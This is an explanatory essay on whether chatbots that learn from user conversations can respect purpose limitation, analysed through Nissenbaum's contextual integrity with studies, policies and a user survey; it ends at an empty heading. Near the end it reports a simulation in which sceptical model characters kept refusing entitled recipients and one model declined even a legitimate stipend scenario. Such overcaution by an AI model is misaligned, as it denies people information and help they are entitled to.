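# Purpose limitation as a constraint on what deployed models learn from users

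## How deployed models learn from users

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation which collects data for stated purposes may not use them for incompatible ones. The best-known version is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The rule is hard to apply to chatbots because people use them for their own reasons, while the companies behind them increasingly use the same conversations to train the next model. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default, though the conclusion about Amazon rests on a notice in the chat interface. Should a model learn from its users only for declared purposes, meaning the uses that a provider states to users when or before it collects their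 data? If so, can anyone enforce that limit inside a model?

In an ordinary case, a woman with epilepsy asks a chatbot to draft a letter requesting different hours from her employer. She explains that poor sleep brings on her seizures and that the early shift is making them worse. The draft is good, and she gives it a thumbs-up. The chatbot's provider now has the letter, a diagnosis linked to her job, and a rating. She clearly wanted the letter, but the thumbs-up is little evidence of what else she wanted, since it could equally mean that she was grateful or that she was happy for the model to be trained on the conversation.

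### Weights and training

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses them to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are largely random. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over millions of sentences, until the model assigns high probabilities to likely words. Developers call this long first stage pre-training.

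Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples that pair a request with a good answer, and training makes that answer more probable. Reinforcement learning instead scores answers the model produces itself and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For chatbots, the score commonly comes from a second model, the reward model, which developers first train to predict which answers people prefer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this two-step procedure, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Preference tuning is a broader term for training on judgements of which answers are better or worse. Some preference-tuning methods skip the reward model and adjust the weights directly from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected.

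A provider normally runs the same weights for everybody, so a change that one person's data makes to those weights can affect every other user. This is why it matters whether a trace of the letter ends up in the weights or somewhere else.

### Traces outside the shared weights

While the woman is chatting, the model receives the conversation so far as part of its input. Her diagnosis shapes the letter without changing the model's weights, and it stops affecting the model when the session ends. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual deployed model as a "static artifact" that gains nothing from use until somebody retrains it. The transcript, however, stays on the provider's servers. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps a regular chat until the user deletes it, then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days.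 The exceptions are chats that the company must keep longer for security or legal reasons and chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Deleting the chat also doesn't delete the letter if ChatGPT saved it as a separate file.

A memory store is text that the provider saves outside the weights and supplies to the model in the same user's later sessions. A stored line such as "has epilepsy, works early shifts" could affect an answer about holidays or job applications months later. It changes only that user's sessions, but it may do so where they never expected the subject to come up. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that saved memories are kept separately from the chat history, so the user has to delete both the memory and the chat in which they first mentioned their condition, along with any file or connected app that contains it. The option "Don't mention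 this again" reduces references to a fact without deleting its source. A project-only setting is closer to a purpose limit, since it confines remembered context to the chats of a single project. Remembered information can also influence the weights, because OpenAI may use it to improve its models on personal accounts where the user has left the training setting on.

An adapter is a middle option between a memory store and a change to the shared weights. It is a small set of extra parameters, trained for one user, group or task, that a provider can attach to the model or remove. The common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. An adapter trained for the letter writer might reflect her preference for short, formal paragraphs and perhaps some of her medical vocabulary.

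In *Separable Expert Architecture*, Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) put everything personal into a bundle of about 2 to 5 megabytes per user: a small adapter, a record of which subject areas the user favours, and vectors that push the model's internal activations towards a style. The provider can then forget a user by deleting the bundle. The researchers tested this on two small open models with four synthetic users, comparing the output without the bundle against a baseline that had never been personalised, and 82 to 89 percent of the checks passed. They attribute the failures to randomness in text generation. That seems reasonable, because the design guarantees that a bundle that isn't loaded cannot affect the output, and the test is only a sanity check. But this guarantee covers only the running system, and the provider would have to separately delete the chat logs used to build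 such a bundle.

It is also unclear how much of an adapter is specific to one person. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters trained independently for different users. It found that 32 directions learned from one group's adapters captured between 54 and 68 percent of the "energy" (roughly, the size) of the changes in other people's adapters, against less than 1 percent for random directions. The researchers therefore built a system that combines shared components with eight trained numbers for each new user, compared with 4.19 million in the private adapter they tested against. A new user has little to delete beyond those eight numbers and the history behind them. The data of earlier users who helped build the shared components is harder to delete, because their contribution is now part of what everyone uses.

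### Ratings and transcripts in the shared weights

A learning loop is a repeated cycle in which interactions become training signals and an updated model goes back into use. In a small example, *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022), people typed instructions to a software agent in a card-collecting game and pressed a positive or negative button as it moved. Each click counted as +1 or −1, the researchers retrained the agent after every round, and its accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points. The players knew that their instructions and feedback would train the agent, so the collection and the training served one declared purpose.

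With a chatbot, more data comes with the rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation history, the latest prompt, the response, and a label recording whether the user had reacted. If the letter went through a system like this, the diagnosis would enter the reward model's training data together with the thumbs-up. The reward model would then score the chatbot's new answers, and reinforcement learning would adjust the chatbot's weights towards the answers that scored well. The chatbot would mostly pick up a tendency, such as writing polite letters with a clear request in the first paragraph. Her own words need not reach the chatbot, although Han and colleagues also drew prompts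 for the reinforcement learning stage from real traffic.

Company policies follow the same pattern of a small gesture with a large attachment:

- OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may send "the entire conversation" into training even if the user has opted out.
- Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, and may train on it. The company cuts the link to the user's ID before it uses the feedback.
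- Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback from a user who has switched off activity saving brings in the last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and material from connected apps. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

Under Google's terms, then, the thumbs-up could also submit whatever else the woman had asked that day. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, call the practice deceptive because rating a response overrides a privacy setting. The companies can answer that they publish these terms, which formally makes training a declared purpose. I doubt that many people think of the terms when they press the button.

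A provider can also train on the transcript itself, with no rating at all. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, take their signal from whatever the user writes next. Suppose the woman had answered the first draft with "make it more formal". Their method runs the model over that draft twice, once with her reply added to the input and once without, and compares the probability of each token:

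$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the draft, $o$ is the user's reply, $y_i$ is the token in question and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it. Training reinforces tokens with positive values, which look better in hindsight, and discourages tokens with negative values, which look worse. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a more formal email, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" receive strongly negative values. If that correction were applied to shared weights, it would make other people's work emails more formal too.

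Training on 14,000 real conversations in this way raised the AlpacaEval score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49.3 to 51.9. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers. The model's score on a test of instruction following also rose, from 83.9 to 85.0. These modest gains required no ratings or paid annotators. When Kleine Buening and colleagues instead fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-4B on the chatbot answers in the same dataset, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Some of those answers came from older and weaker models, so the comparison is not clean. Still, it suggests that much of a transcript's value lies in what the user wrote, which also contains the diagnosis.

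Deleting data works badly once a model has trained on it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that a deleted chat will not train future models but remains in training runs already under way and in models already trained. Schneider and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to remove one person's influence from shared weights without retraining. OpenAI points out that its models do not store copies of their training data, and there is indeed no file containing the letter. But researchers have extracted passages of training text from models and built tests that infer whether particular data were used in training. One letter among millions probably leaves a faint trace, and nobody can simply look it up and erase it.

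### What a purpose limit could restrict

The most familiar limits govern which data enter training. They include opt-outs, OpenAI's default of not training on business customers' content, and filters that remove identifying details. Among the six developers that King and colleagues examined, only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and other identifying details from chats before training. A filter might remove the woman's name and employer but still leave a recognisable account of her job, shifts and seizures.

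A limit could instead govern what the trained model comes to know or do. The provider would train on the letter, hoping to improve how the model handles requests to employers, while preventing it from retaining that this woman has epilepsy. This is an example of scoping, which means using technical methods to restrict what a model learns, keeps or can use to a stated purpose. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial precedent. It describes a system that splits a user's message into components and sorts them by their relation to the original task. If the woman wrote "you got my start time wrong, make it warmer, and find me a neurologist", the correction would count as a requirement of the task and train an adapter that holds default behaviour. The request for warmth would train a second adapter that intervenes only where such a refinement seems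 to apply, and the request for a neurologist would produce no update. The system shows that developers can treat parts of a message differently in training, but it sorts them only by relevance to the task, so a diagnosis included in a correction could still be used for training.

The remaining possibility is to limit what the model is later used for. Even if the filters worked and the model retained nothing about the woman, her employer could use the improved model to rank requests for different hours, or to guess from staff emails who has a chronic illness. OpenAI states that it uses training data to develop capabilities such as reasoning, and not to build profiles of individuals or personalise ads to them. That commitment covers OpenAI's use of the data but not what customers do with the capabilities. Limiting use also doesn't prevent memorisation, since a model used only to draft letters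 might still have memorised her diagnosis.

### Why people want the limit and why others resist it

Privacy is the obvious reason for wanting a purpose limit. King and colleagues note that people reveal more about a health condition in conversation than on a form because they supply the circumstances. The letter, for example, contains a condition, its trigger and a workplace problem in a few lines. Trust is another reason, since a person who cannot tell where a disclosure will end up has reason to leave out the details that would make the letter useful. A third is security, because a system that learns from everyone also learns from people who wish to corrupt it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones, which leaves it open to poisoning, in which someone supplies manipulated data or feedback to steer the trained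 model.

Companies resist purpose limitation because training on user data is effective. Meta refined its social chatbots through 15 generations, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight models it deployed after launch increased user engagement. Engagement is a commercial measure, and increasing it does not obviously benefit the user. Safety is a more sympathetic reason to use the data. Google uses feedback to help detect and avoid unsafe requests and responses, and Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train its safeguards team's models. A strict rule could block such uses even where the woman herself would welcome them.

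A general model uses the same weights to draft letters, write programs and answer medical questions, so a provider cannot list every future use when it collects a chat. Google's list of purposes accordingly includes "Develop new services", which rules out very little. A narrower purpose, such as "to improve the drafting of letters", would reassure someone using the model to write letters, but it would be hard to honour because the same weights serve every task.

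## Contextual integrity as a test of reuse

The theory of contextual integrity gives critics of a broad declared purpose, such as "Develop new services", a way to judge the purpose itself. It defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of its social context. For example, a patient may properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the doctor may not properly pass it to the patient's employer. Under this theory, a company's privacy notice is at most one consideration among several.

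The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public. Anyone in the street may look at a passer-by, so it is not obvious how watching could violate that person's privacy. Her answer builds on Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice", the idea that each area of life has its own rules for distributing what matters there. Information has such rules too, and surveillance that breaks them is unjust even if it uncovers no secrets. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum argues that people mostly want information to flow appropriately, and denies that the right to privacy is a right to control personal information or to restrict access to it.

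### Parameters, norms and evaluation

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five parameters:

- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the information type, such as a diagnosis or a salary
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, sale or legal compulsion.

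Contextual integrity identifies people by their social roles, because it matters that a recipient is a doctor and not merely "Person A". A description of an information flow that omits a parameter is ambiguous and can hide what has changed. A street camera, for instance, removes the reciprocity that was part of the transmission principle, because passers-by can see who on the street is looking at them but not who is watching through the camera. Defenders of the camera leave out this change when they point out that passers-by could already see each other.

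Norms belong to contexts, which are spheres of social life such as healthcare, education and friendship. A flow of information that departs from established norms is presumed wrong, but its defenders can still justify it by considering who gains and who loses, how the flow affects values such as fairness and political freedom, and whether it helps or hinders the ends of the context. The appeal to ends is the most distinctive part of the theory. If we considered only interests, we would weigh patients' interest in medical confidentiality against employers' interest in healthy recruits. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which harms other people's health as well as their own. The same reasoning can also support disclosure against a patient's interests, as when doctors report a contagious disease to public health officials.

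*Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, a step-by-step guide to the method by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, adds the case of a lacuna, where no existing norm covers a flow of information. A lacuna requires the same evaluation as a breach.

### The letter before and after training

When a provider trains on the epilepsy letter, four of the five parameters of contextual integrity change. Information from the letter may flow again when a stranger uses the trained model.

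| Parameter | Drafting the letter | Training on the chat | A stranger using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman | Nobody, unless the output reveals something about her |
| Sender | The woman, asking for help | The provider's chat service | The provider, through the model |
| Recipient | The provider, as drafting assistant | The provider, as model developer | Any user |
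| Information type | Her diagnosis, its trigger, her shift and her request | The same, plus her rating and perhaps other chats | Usually a habit of letter writing, rarely a detail of her case |
| Transmission principle | Given in confidence to get a letter written | A default setting, or terms attached to the thumbs-up | Supplied on request |

If recipients were identified only by company name, the first two columns would list the same one. Including their roles distinguishes them, because people expect different things of someone who drafts their letters and someone who builds products.

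The thumbs-up raises a difficulty that Nissenbaum discusses under the name "data primitives". A mouse click reaches a computer as an electrical pulse, and norms apply only once someone interprets it as, say, a search for information about syphilis. The thumbs-up likewise means something different to the woman than it does under the provider's terms. Nissenbaum argues that treating consent as sufficient when people cannot grasp the meaning of the data "makes a mockery of choice".

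Training on the letter breaches the norms for health matters told in confidence. Someone who thinks chatbots are too new to have norms would call it a gap in the norms instead, but the evaluation would be the same. The provider and its future users gain from better letters, and the woman may gain a little too, but she bears the risk that her diagnosis resurfaces. Fairness counts against letting a click on a rating button override a privacy setting. Letters also serve their purpose less well when people hold back details for fear of reuse. All these objections are much stronger if the model can reproduce her details than if it has only learned to put the request in the first paragraph. The verdict therefore depends heavily on what the model retains, which is an empirical question.

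### A norm in temporal logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) translated part of the theory into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened and what must happen later. In the model, agents in various roles send each other messages containing information about a subject. Each message may change what the agents know, and a sequence of such states and actions forms a trace (Datta, Blocki and colleagues, *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*). A privacy policy separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones.

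The norms come in two kinds. A positive norm permits a transmission if some condition holds, as when the US health privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital disclose records for treatment. A negative norm forbids a transmission unless some condition holds. For example, HIPAA generally forbids disclosing psychotherapy notes without the patient's authorisation. A transmission is acceptable if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it.

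A negative norm for the letter might look like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{send}(p_1,p_2,m)\wedge \mathrm{contains}(m,q,t)\wedge t\in \mathit{health}\\
&\wedge\ \mathrm{inrole}(p_1,\mathit{assistant})\wedge \mathrm{inrole}(p_2,\mathit{developer})\wedge \mathrm{inrole}(q,\mathit{client})\\
&\rightarrow\ \neg\,\mathrm{withdraws}(q)\ \ \mathcal{S}\ \ \mathrm{agrees}(q)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $p_1$ is the sender, $p_2$ the recipient, $q$ the subject, $t$ the information type and $m$ the message. The last line is the transmission principle, and $\mathcal{S}$ stands for "since". Under this rule, a drafting assistant may send a client's health information to a model developer only if the client has agreed to this and has not since withdrawn the agreement.

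Writing the norm out exposes two gaps. The logic doesn't define what counts as agreeing, so a company could record every thumbs-up as an agreement and pass the test. The norm also applies only when one agent sends something to another, so it doesn't cover a provider that counts as a single agent and trains on chats it already holds. An auditor could make the norm apply by treating the chat service and the training team as separate agents. The later logic of Datta and colleagues deals with the problem more directly, since it covers uses of information as well as transmissions.

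Purpose is harder to formalise. A log can record who sent what and when, but Datta and colleagues class the purpose of a disclosure as subjective and say it may need human judgement. Their auditing algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest as a smaller policy for people to check. They tested it by checking simulated logs against the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule. A similar system could verify that no chat entered training after its user had opted out, but it could not establish by itself that a training run served only "to improve the drafting of letters".

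### Where purpose enters

Contextual integrity uses purpose in two ways, although purpose is not one of its five parameters. Purpose can be part of a transmission principle, as when a patient gives a doctor information for treatment. The theory also considers the ends of the context itself, such as healthcare, when it evaluates a flow of information. Purpose limitation relies on the first kind of purpose, which a company can change by editing its privacy notice, whereas it cannot change what healthcare is for.

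The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use to the parameters of contextual integrity, partly because US privacy rules mention it so often. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded", because a company can obtain data by buying the firm that holds them, even where the law would have restricted or prohibited a transfer between the two firms. Training on stored chats is an even clearer case for adding use, since the data don't have to leave the company.

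Contextual integrity does not depend on declared purposes, so it can permit an undeclared use. Suppose a provider's notice mentions only answering users' requests, and its staff discover that the model gives dangerous advice about missed doses of epilepsy medicine. They use the affected chats, in strict confidence, to correct the fault. A literal reading of purpose limitation would forbid this, though a lawyer might find the new use compatible with the original one. Contextual integrity offers a good case for allowing it, because the use protects patients at little risk to them, and it resembles the disease reporting that Nissenbaum defends.

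A use can also violate contextual integrity even when the provider declared it in full. For example, a notice might state that chats will train a tool for employers to predict sick leave, and the woman might click "I agree". The use would match the declared purpose, but she disclosed her diagnosis to get help with her employer, and the tool would give employers a new advantage over people like her. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer notices cannot solve this problem, because the consent model assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. She wants substantive norms that limit what websites may collect, whom they may share it with and on what conditions.

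A company's declaration of purpose cannot make an inappropriate flow of information appropriate, but it is still useful as evidence of what people had reason to expect and as a promise that others can hold the company to.

### Which context governs a chatbot?

A general chatbot may help with a diagnosis, a spreadsheet and a divorce in the same afternoon, so its context is open to dispute. If every verdict depends on the context, that dispute can decide the case. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, makes this objection from the point of view of a neutral judge. Advocates of the theory have compared web search to research in a public library, where reading habits are confidential. Google could reply that its users are consumers of its services, or an audience for its advertisers. Even the library comparison can be used to argue against privacy. Diamantis had to hand over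 a driving licence to get a library card, so by analogy Google could demand identification before every search.

Nissenbaum answers that a medium is not itself a context. In passages that Diamantis quotes, she says that a bank has the same duties online as in a branch, and that social networking sites do not create a new context with its own rules. For a chatbot, this means the norms depend on the context of the conversation, not on the product. The letter falls under both health and employment, but which takes priority hardly matters here because both restrict passing on a diagnosis.

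The answer is convincing for conversations as clear as this one, but it is hard to apply to training. A provider would have to sort millions of chats by context before training a shared model on them, or apply the strictest norms to all of them. Some chats have no obvious counterpart, such as a months-long exchange with a chatbot that the user treats as a friend. Two of the theory's supporters, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), report in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* that their research project made progress on deriving norms from a context's purpose, but that more work is needed on how contexts form and acquire their purposes.

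### Custom and drift

The theory has a presumption in favour of established norms, which a critic may suspect serve the powerful. Nissenbaum accepts the label "conservative" but makes the presumption rebuttable. She reasons that long-standing norms usually reflect a settlement among competing interests, and hopes that the evaluation will expose those that are merely tyrannical. The presumption also has less force where a practice has no real precedent. She says an analyst can then map the flow of information and go straight to evaluating interests, values and ends.

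Slow change is a more serious problem. Diamantis argues that companies can change what they do in steps too small to provoke anyone, until people expect the practice the companies wanted all along. Court errors would make this worse, because a company can return with a slightly different version of a practice that a judge wrongly forbids, whereas people get used to one that a judge wrongly allows, and the next judge then faces a new norm. The six developers that King and colleagues examined already appear to train on chats by default, and in ten years a court might well regard that as normal.

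One reply is that a common practice is not yet a norm. Many users may not know about the default, and people can hardly have settled on an arrangement they have never heard of. That reply will weaken as the practice becomes familiar. The appeal to ends should last longer, because patients will still need to speak frankly to whoever helps them, whatever the default. But people can dispute ends too. Diamantis doubts that judges could balance freedom, efficiency, security and other ends predictably, but does not claim that any rival theory would do better. One repair Diamantis suggests is to describe the context from the point of view of one chosen party, such as the person whose data are used. For reuse in training, the user's point of view seems a sensible choice, since the company already writes the terms.

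### Can weights be a recipient?

Nissenbaum defines a flow as passing from one party to another, and the recipient's role carries duties. Model weights cannot promise confidentiality or be blamed for breaching it, so it makes little sense to treat them as a recipient in the way a doctor or employer is. It is simpler to treat the company as the recipient and the weights as one place where it stores what it has learned. Other users also become recipients if the model reveals the information to them.

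This reply leaves out the harmless-looking middle stage, when the letter has changed some parameters but nobody has seen the effect yet. A parameter change, like the electrical pulse from a mouse click, has no meaning that people have norms about. Nissenbaum's treatment of inference helps with this stage. When the retailer Target used purchase records to identify pregnant customers, it could say that it already held the records lawfully. Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold one kind of information does not extend to whatever a company can derive from it, and that each new flow needs its own evaluation. A provider's right to store a chat therefore does not settle what it may do with a model trained on that chat.

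Her argument also applies to people who never used the chatbot. If a model learned from thousands of letters to recognise chronic illness in staff emails, each employee it flagged would have health information flow to an employer in a new way. Purpose limitation applied to the original chats would protect the letter writers, but these employees never gave the provider any data.

*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) takes a more technical approach. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what training produces. A number called $\epsilon$ sets the limit, with smaller values giving stronger protection. The paper uses the social context to guide the choice of $\epsilon$, and also extends contextual integrity to flows that involve machine learning. For example, a diagnosis given in confidence might call for a much smaller $\epsilon$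 than a rating of a joke. The limit applies to the letter's influence on the weights whether or not the weights count as a recipient, but it does not settle whether the finished model serves an acceptable purpose.

### How machine-learning researchers use the theory

Computer scientists have taken up contextual integrity mainly to test whether chatbots and agents handle private information properly. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, compared nine such studies with four tenets taken from Nissenbaum. Their results were:

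- One of the nine treated privacy as appropriate flow. The others measured leaks of sensitive data, the sharing of more than a task required, or breaches of regulations.
- None compared flows with actual social norms.
- Seven specified all five parameters.
- None evaluated whether the norms were legitimate, or even mentioned the procedure for doing so.

The studies used laws or the opinions of survey respondents and annotators in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that taking a stranger's photograph on a train may be legal and still violate privacy. Opinions can mislead in the other direction, since people may dislike a rule that doctors must report certain diseases even though it serves the purposes of healthcare. A model's judgement can also change when someone rewords the question or reorders the possible answers. The review found that none of the nine studies accounted for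 either effect, although several averaged repeated answers to the same prompt.

The complaint about norms sets a very high standard. Laws and surveys are the most accessible evidence of what norms are, and Nissenbaum herself cites both in support of the theory. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) built a system that turned users' privacy expectations into logical rules and checked information flows against them. The review accepts surveys as a starting point, to be followed by deliberation among researchers, officials and industry. That may be the right way to settle a public norm, but nobody could do it for each chat.

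The missing evaluation is a more damaging finding, and it is not new. *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science* (Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum, 2017) surveyed earlier work in computer science and found no technical contribution based on the theory's normative side. Without the evaluation, a study can show that a flow is unusual but not whether it is wrong. This matters for new practices such as training on users' chats. As the review describes them, the nine studies concern what models disclose or judge acceptable, and none addresses whether a provider should train on the conversation.

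### How models handle such norms

If companies are to sort chats by context, they will probably use models to do it. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, offer some evidence on how well models apply contextual norms. They simulated text conversations in which one character, played by a language model, held a private detail and another tried to obtain it. The main experiments used tax or social security numbers, bank account numbers and home addresses, in four types of scenario. The paper illustrates them with a buyer's address on an online marketplace:

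| Type | Does the situation require the address? | Who asks for it? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No, the buyer is only comparing laptops | Another shopper | Withhold |
| II | No, the buyer is only comparing laptops | A courier firm's employee, with no delivery to arrange | Withhold |
| III | Yes, the buyer has ordered something | The retailer's marketing team | Withhold |
| IV | Yes, the buyer has ordered something | The delivery team | Share |

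In the baseline condition, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the characters, the holders withheld the detail in every Type I conversation and shared it in every Type IV conversation. They made more mistakes in Type III than in Type II. The other three models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Maverick, also always shared with the rightful recipient but sometimes disclosed to the wrong one in Type III. In one scenario, a billing office needed bank details to pay a refund, but the holder gave them to a fellow student who asked. This happened under all three wordings of the requirement that Ebead and colleagues tried.

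Type III has the same structure as reuse in training. Drafting the letter requires the diagnosis, but that doesn't mean the model developer needs it. A filter that checked only whether a detail was relevant to the conversation would let the diagnosis through, as would the message-sorting system described earlier.

The evidence is limited. The scenario types also differed in their activities and roles, so the genuine need may not explain all the extra errors in Type III. Gemini models generated all the scenarios, the conversations were in English, and the models tested were no longer the strongest available. Playing a character who leaks a bank number is a different task from classifying a chat for training.

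Sceptical characters gave away less, but they sometimes kept refusing people who were entitled to the information. In Ebead and colleagues' scoring, a character that always withholds is right in the first three types and wrong every time in the fourth. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to play the characters at all, even in a scenario where a university employee needed a student's bank details to arrange a stipend. Ebead and colleagues report those refusals separately because declining to take part in a simulation is different from deciding what to share within it.

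## What users say about reuse of their conversations

The most detailed survey of the norms people hold about their chats gives little support to purpose limitation. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 ChatGPT users in the United States to judge scenarios in which their conversations went to another organisation. Their ratings changed with the safeguards described, but the purpose of the sharing had no detectable effect.

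### The vignette experiment

Each participant read 30 short scenarios, known as vignettes, which gave 9,000 judgements on each of two questions. Every vignette followed the same template, with seven blanks that the survey filled at random:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurance company or a big tech company
- its location (the United States, the European Union or China)
- the purpose, with eight options that included training future AI models, personalising advertising and fighting terrorism
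- the content, which was either all the user's conversations or only those on one subject, such as health or work
- whether anyone had asked for the user's consent in advance, merely informed them of the collection, or told them nothing
- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether identifying information was removed.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the use was appropriate, and how far they agreed that it would concern them. Tran and colleagues analysed each set of ratings with a linear mixed model, which in simplified form is

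$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_{ijk} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of vignette $j$, each $x_{ijk}$ records whether a particular option appeared in it, $u_i$ allows for people who give high or low ratings throughout, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. Each $\beta_k$ is the number of points that an option adds or subtracts compared with a reference option. The main estimates were:

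| Change in the vignette | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not informed, instead of asked for consent | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| User informed, instead of asked for consent | −0.37 (not significant) | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |
| Identifying information not removed | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Training future AI models, instead of improving user experience | −0.38 (not significant) | +0.54 (not significant) |
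| Personalising advertising, instead of improving user experience | −0.71 (not significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Fighting terrorism, instead of improving user experience | −1.41 (not significant) | +0.50 (not significant) |

The recipient, its location and the content had no significant effect either. The three factors that mattered all belong to what contextual integrity calls the transmission principle.

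Even these effects are small on a 100-point scale. The average rating for appropriateness was 37.6. With every safeguard, a hospital using the conversations to improve people's experience of AI scored about 41, which is still on the disagreement side of the scale. Informing people raised ratings almost as much as asking for their consent, so the "consent" effect mostly reflects lower ratings when people weren't told. The small difference between informing and asking may partly reflect the wording, since the vignettes described someone asking for consent but not the user giving it.

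The evidence for anonymisation is weaker than the paper reports. Its results table gives a p-value below 0.001, but the t-value of −2.36 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The rows for China and the European Union also repeat two of the recipient estimates, so the table's figures for the effect of location on appropriateness are probably copying errors.

### Why the result is awkward, and how far it reaches

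Purpose limitation assumes that a change of purpose matters. If a company collects chats to answer questions, using them to target advertising is supposed to be more objectionable than using them to improve the chatbot. Participants rated two very similar uses less than one point apart. If users see no difference, regulators might serve them better by requiring companies to notify them and remove names than by restricting the purposes for which chats are used.

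However, all eight purposes in the experiment were secondary uses. No vignette described the recipient using a conversation for what the user originally wanted, and none mentioned the purposes the provider had declared. The experiment therefore compared kinds of reuse with each other, not declared purposes with undeclared ones. People who object equally to all reuse would produce this same pattern, and they would probably support a strict purpose limit.

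The vignettes also described sharing with another organisation, whereas when a provider trains on its own users' chats, the purpose may be the main thing that changes. Someone upset that a stranger has their conversations may not care much what the stranger does with them, but might still distinguish between two ways OpenAI uses them.

Failing to detect an effect does not rule one out, but the data limit how large it could be. The published standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −2.7 to +1.9 points for the change in appropriateness when the purpose is training future models rather than improving user experience. The intervals for the other purposes all lie within 3.6 points of zero. A large average effect is therefore unlikely in this design, but the study could easily have missed one as small as the anonymisation effect.

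The survey's design may have hidden some of the effect. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues required participants to spend at least five seconds on each vignette. This made the survey notably longer and less popular, so they dropped the requirement and screened out people who finished very quickly. Some participants had evidently been skimming. The three factors that mattered also came last in the template, after the recipient, location, purpose and content, so their position may have increased their apparent influence. The participants were recruited online from one country, and men, Democrats and graduates were over-represented.

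In another part of the same survey, however, participants' willingness to share the same chat history varied with its proposed use. Their willingness to give a chatbot access in exchange for more personalised responses averaged 62.9 out of 100, compared with 47.7 for improving search results, 46.9 for product recommendations, 32.6 for moderating their social media and 26.6 for making their own posts more popular. These questions changed the recipient and the benefit along with the purpose, and Tran and colleagues added them after registering their original plan, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Still, they make it hard to believe that people are indifferent to what happens to their chats.

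Earlier vignette studies did find that purpose matters. *Measuring Americans' Comfort with Research Uses of Their Social Media Data* (Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton, 2021) found that Facebook users' comfort with a study depended on its purpose, the type of content, the researcher's field and whether users knew about the collection. *Measuring Privacy* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2016) found that people's privacy judgements depended on who received information and how the recipient used it, even for information usually considered sensitive.

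Tran and colleagues took several of their factors, including purpose, from this line of research. Chats may be more private than Facebook posts, so that people object to sharing them for any reason. Distrust may also have grown. Based on the 2021 study, Tran and colleagues expected average agreement of between 50 and 60 with the statement that online companies collect too much personal information, but the average was 74.9. Comparing these studies cannot separate the two explanations, because the data, the participants and the year all differed.

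### Asking about training directly

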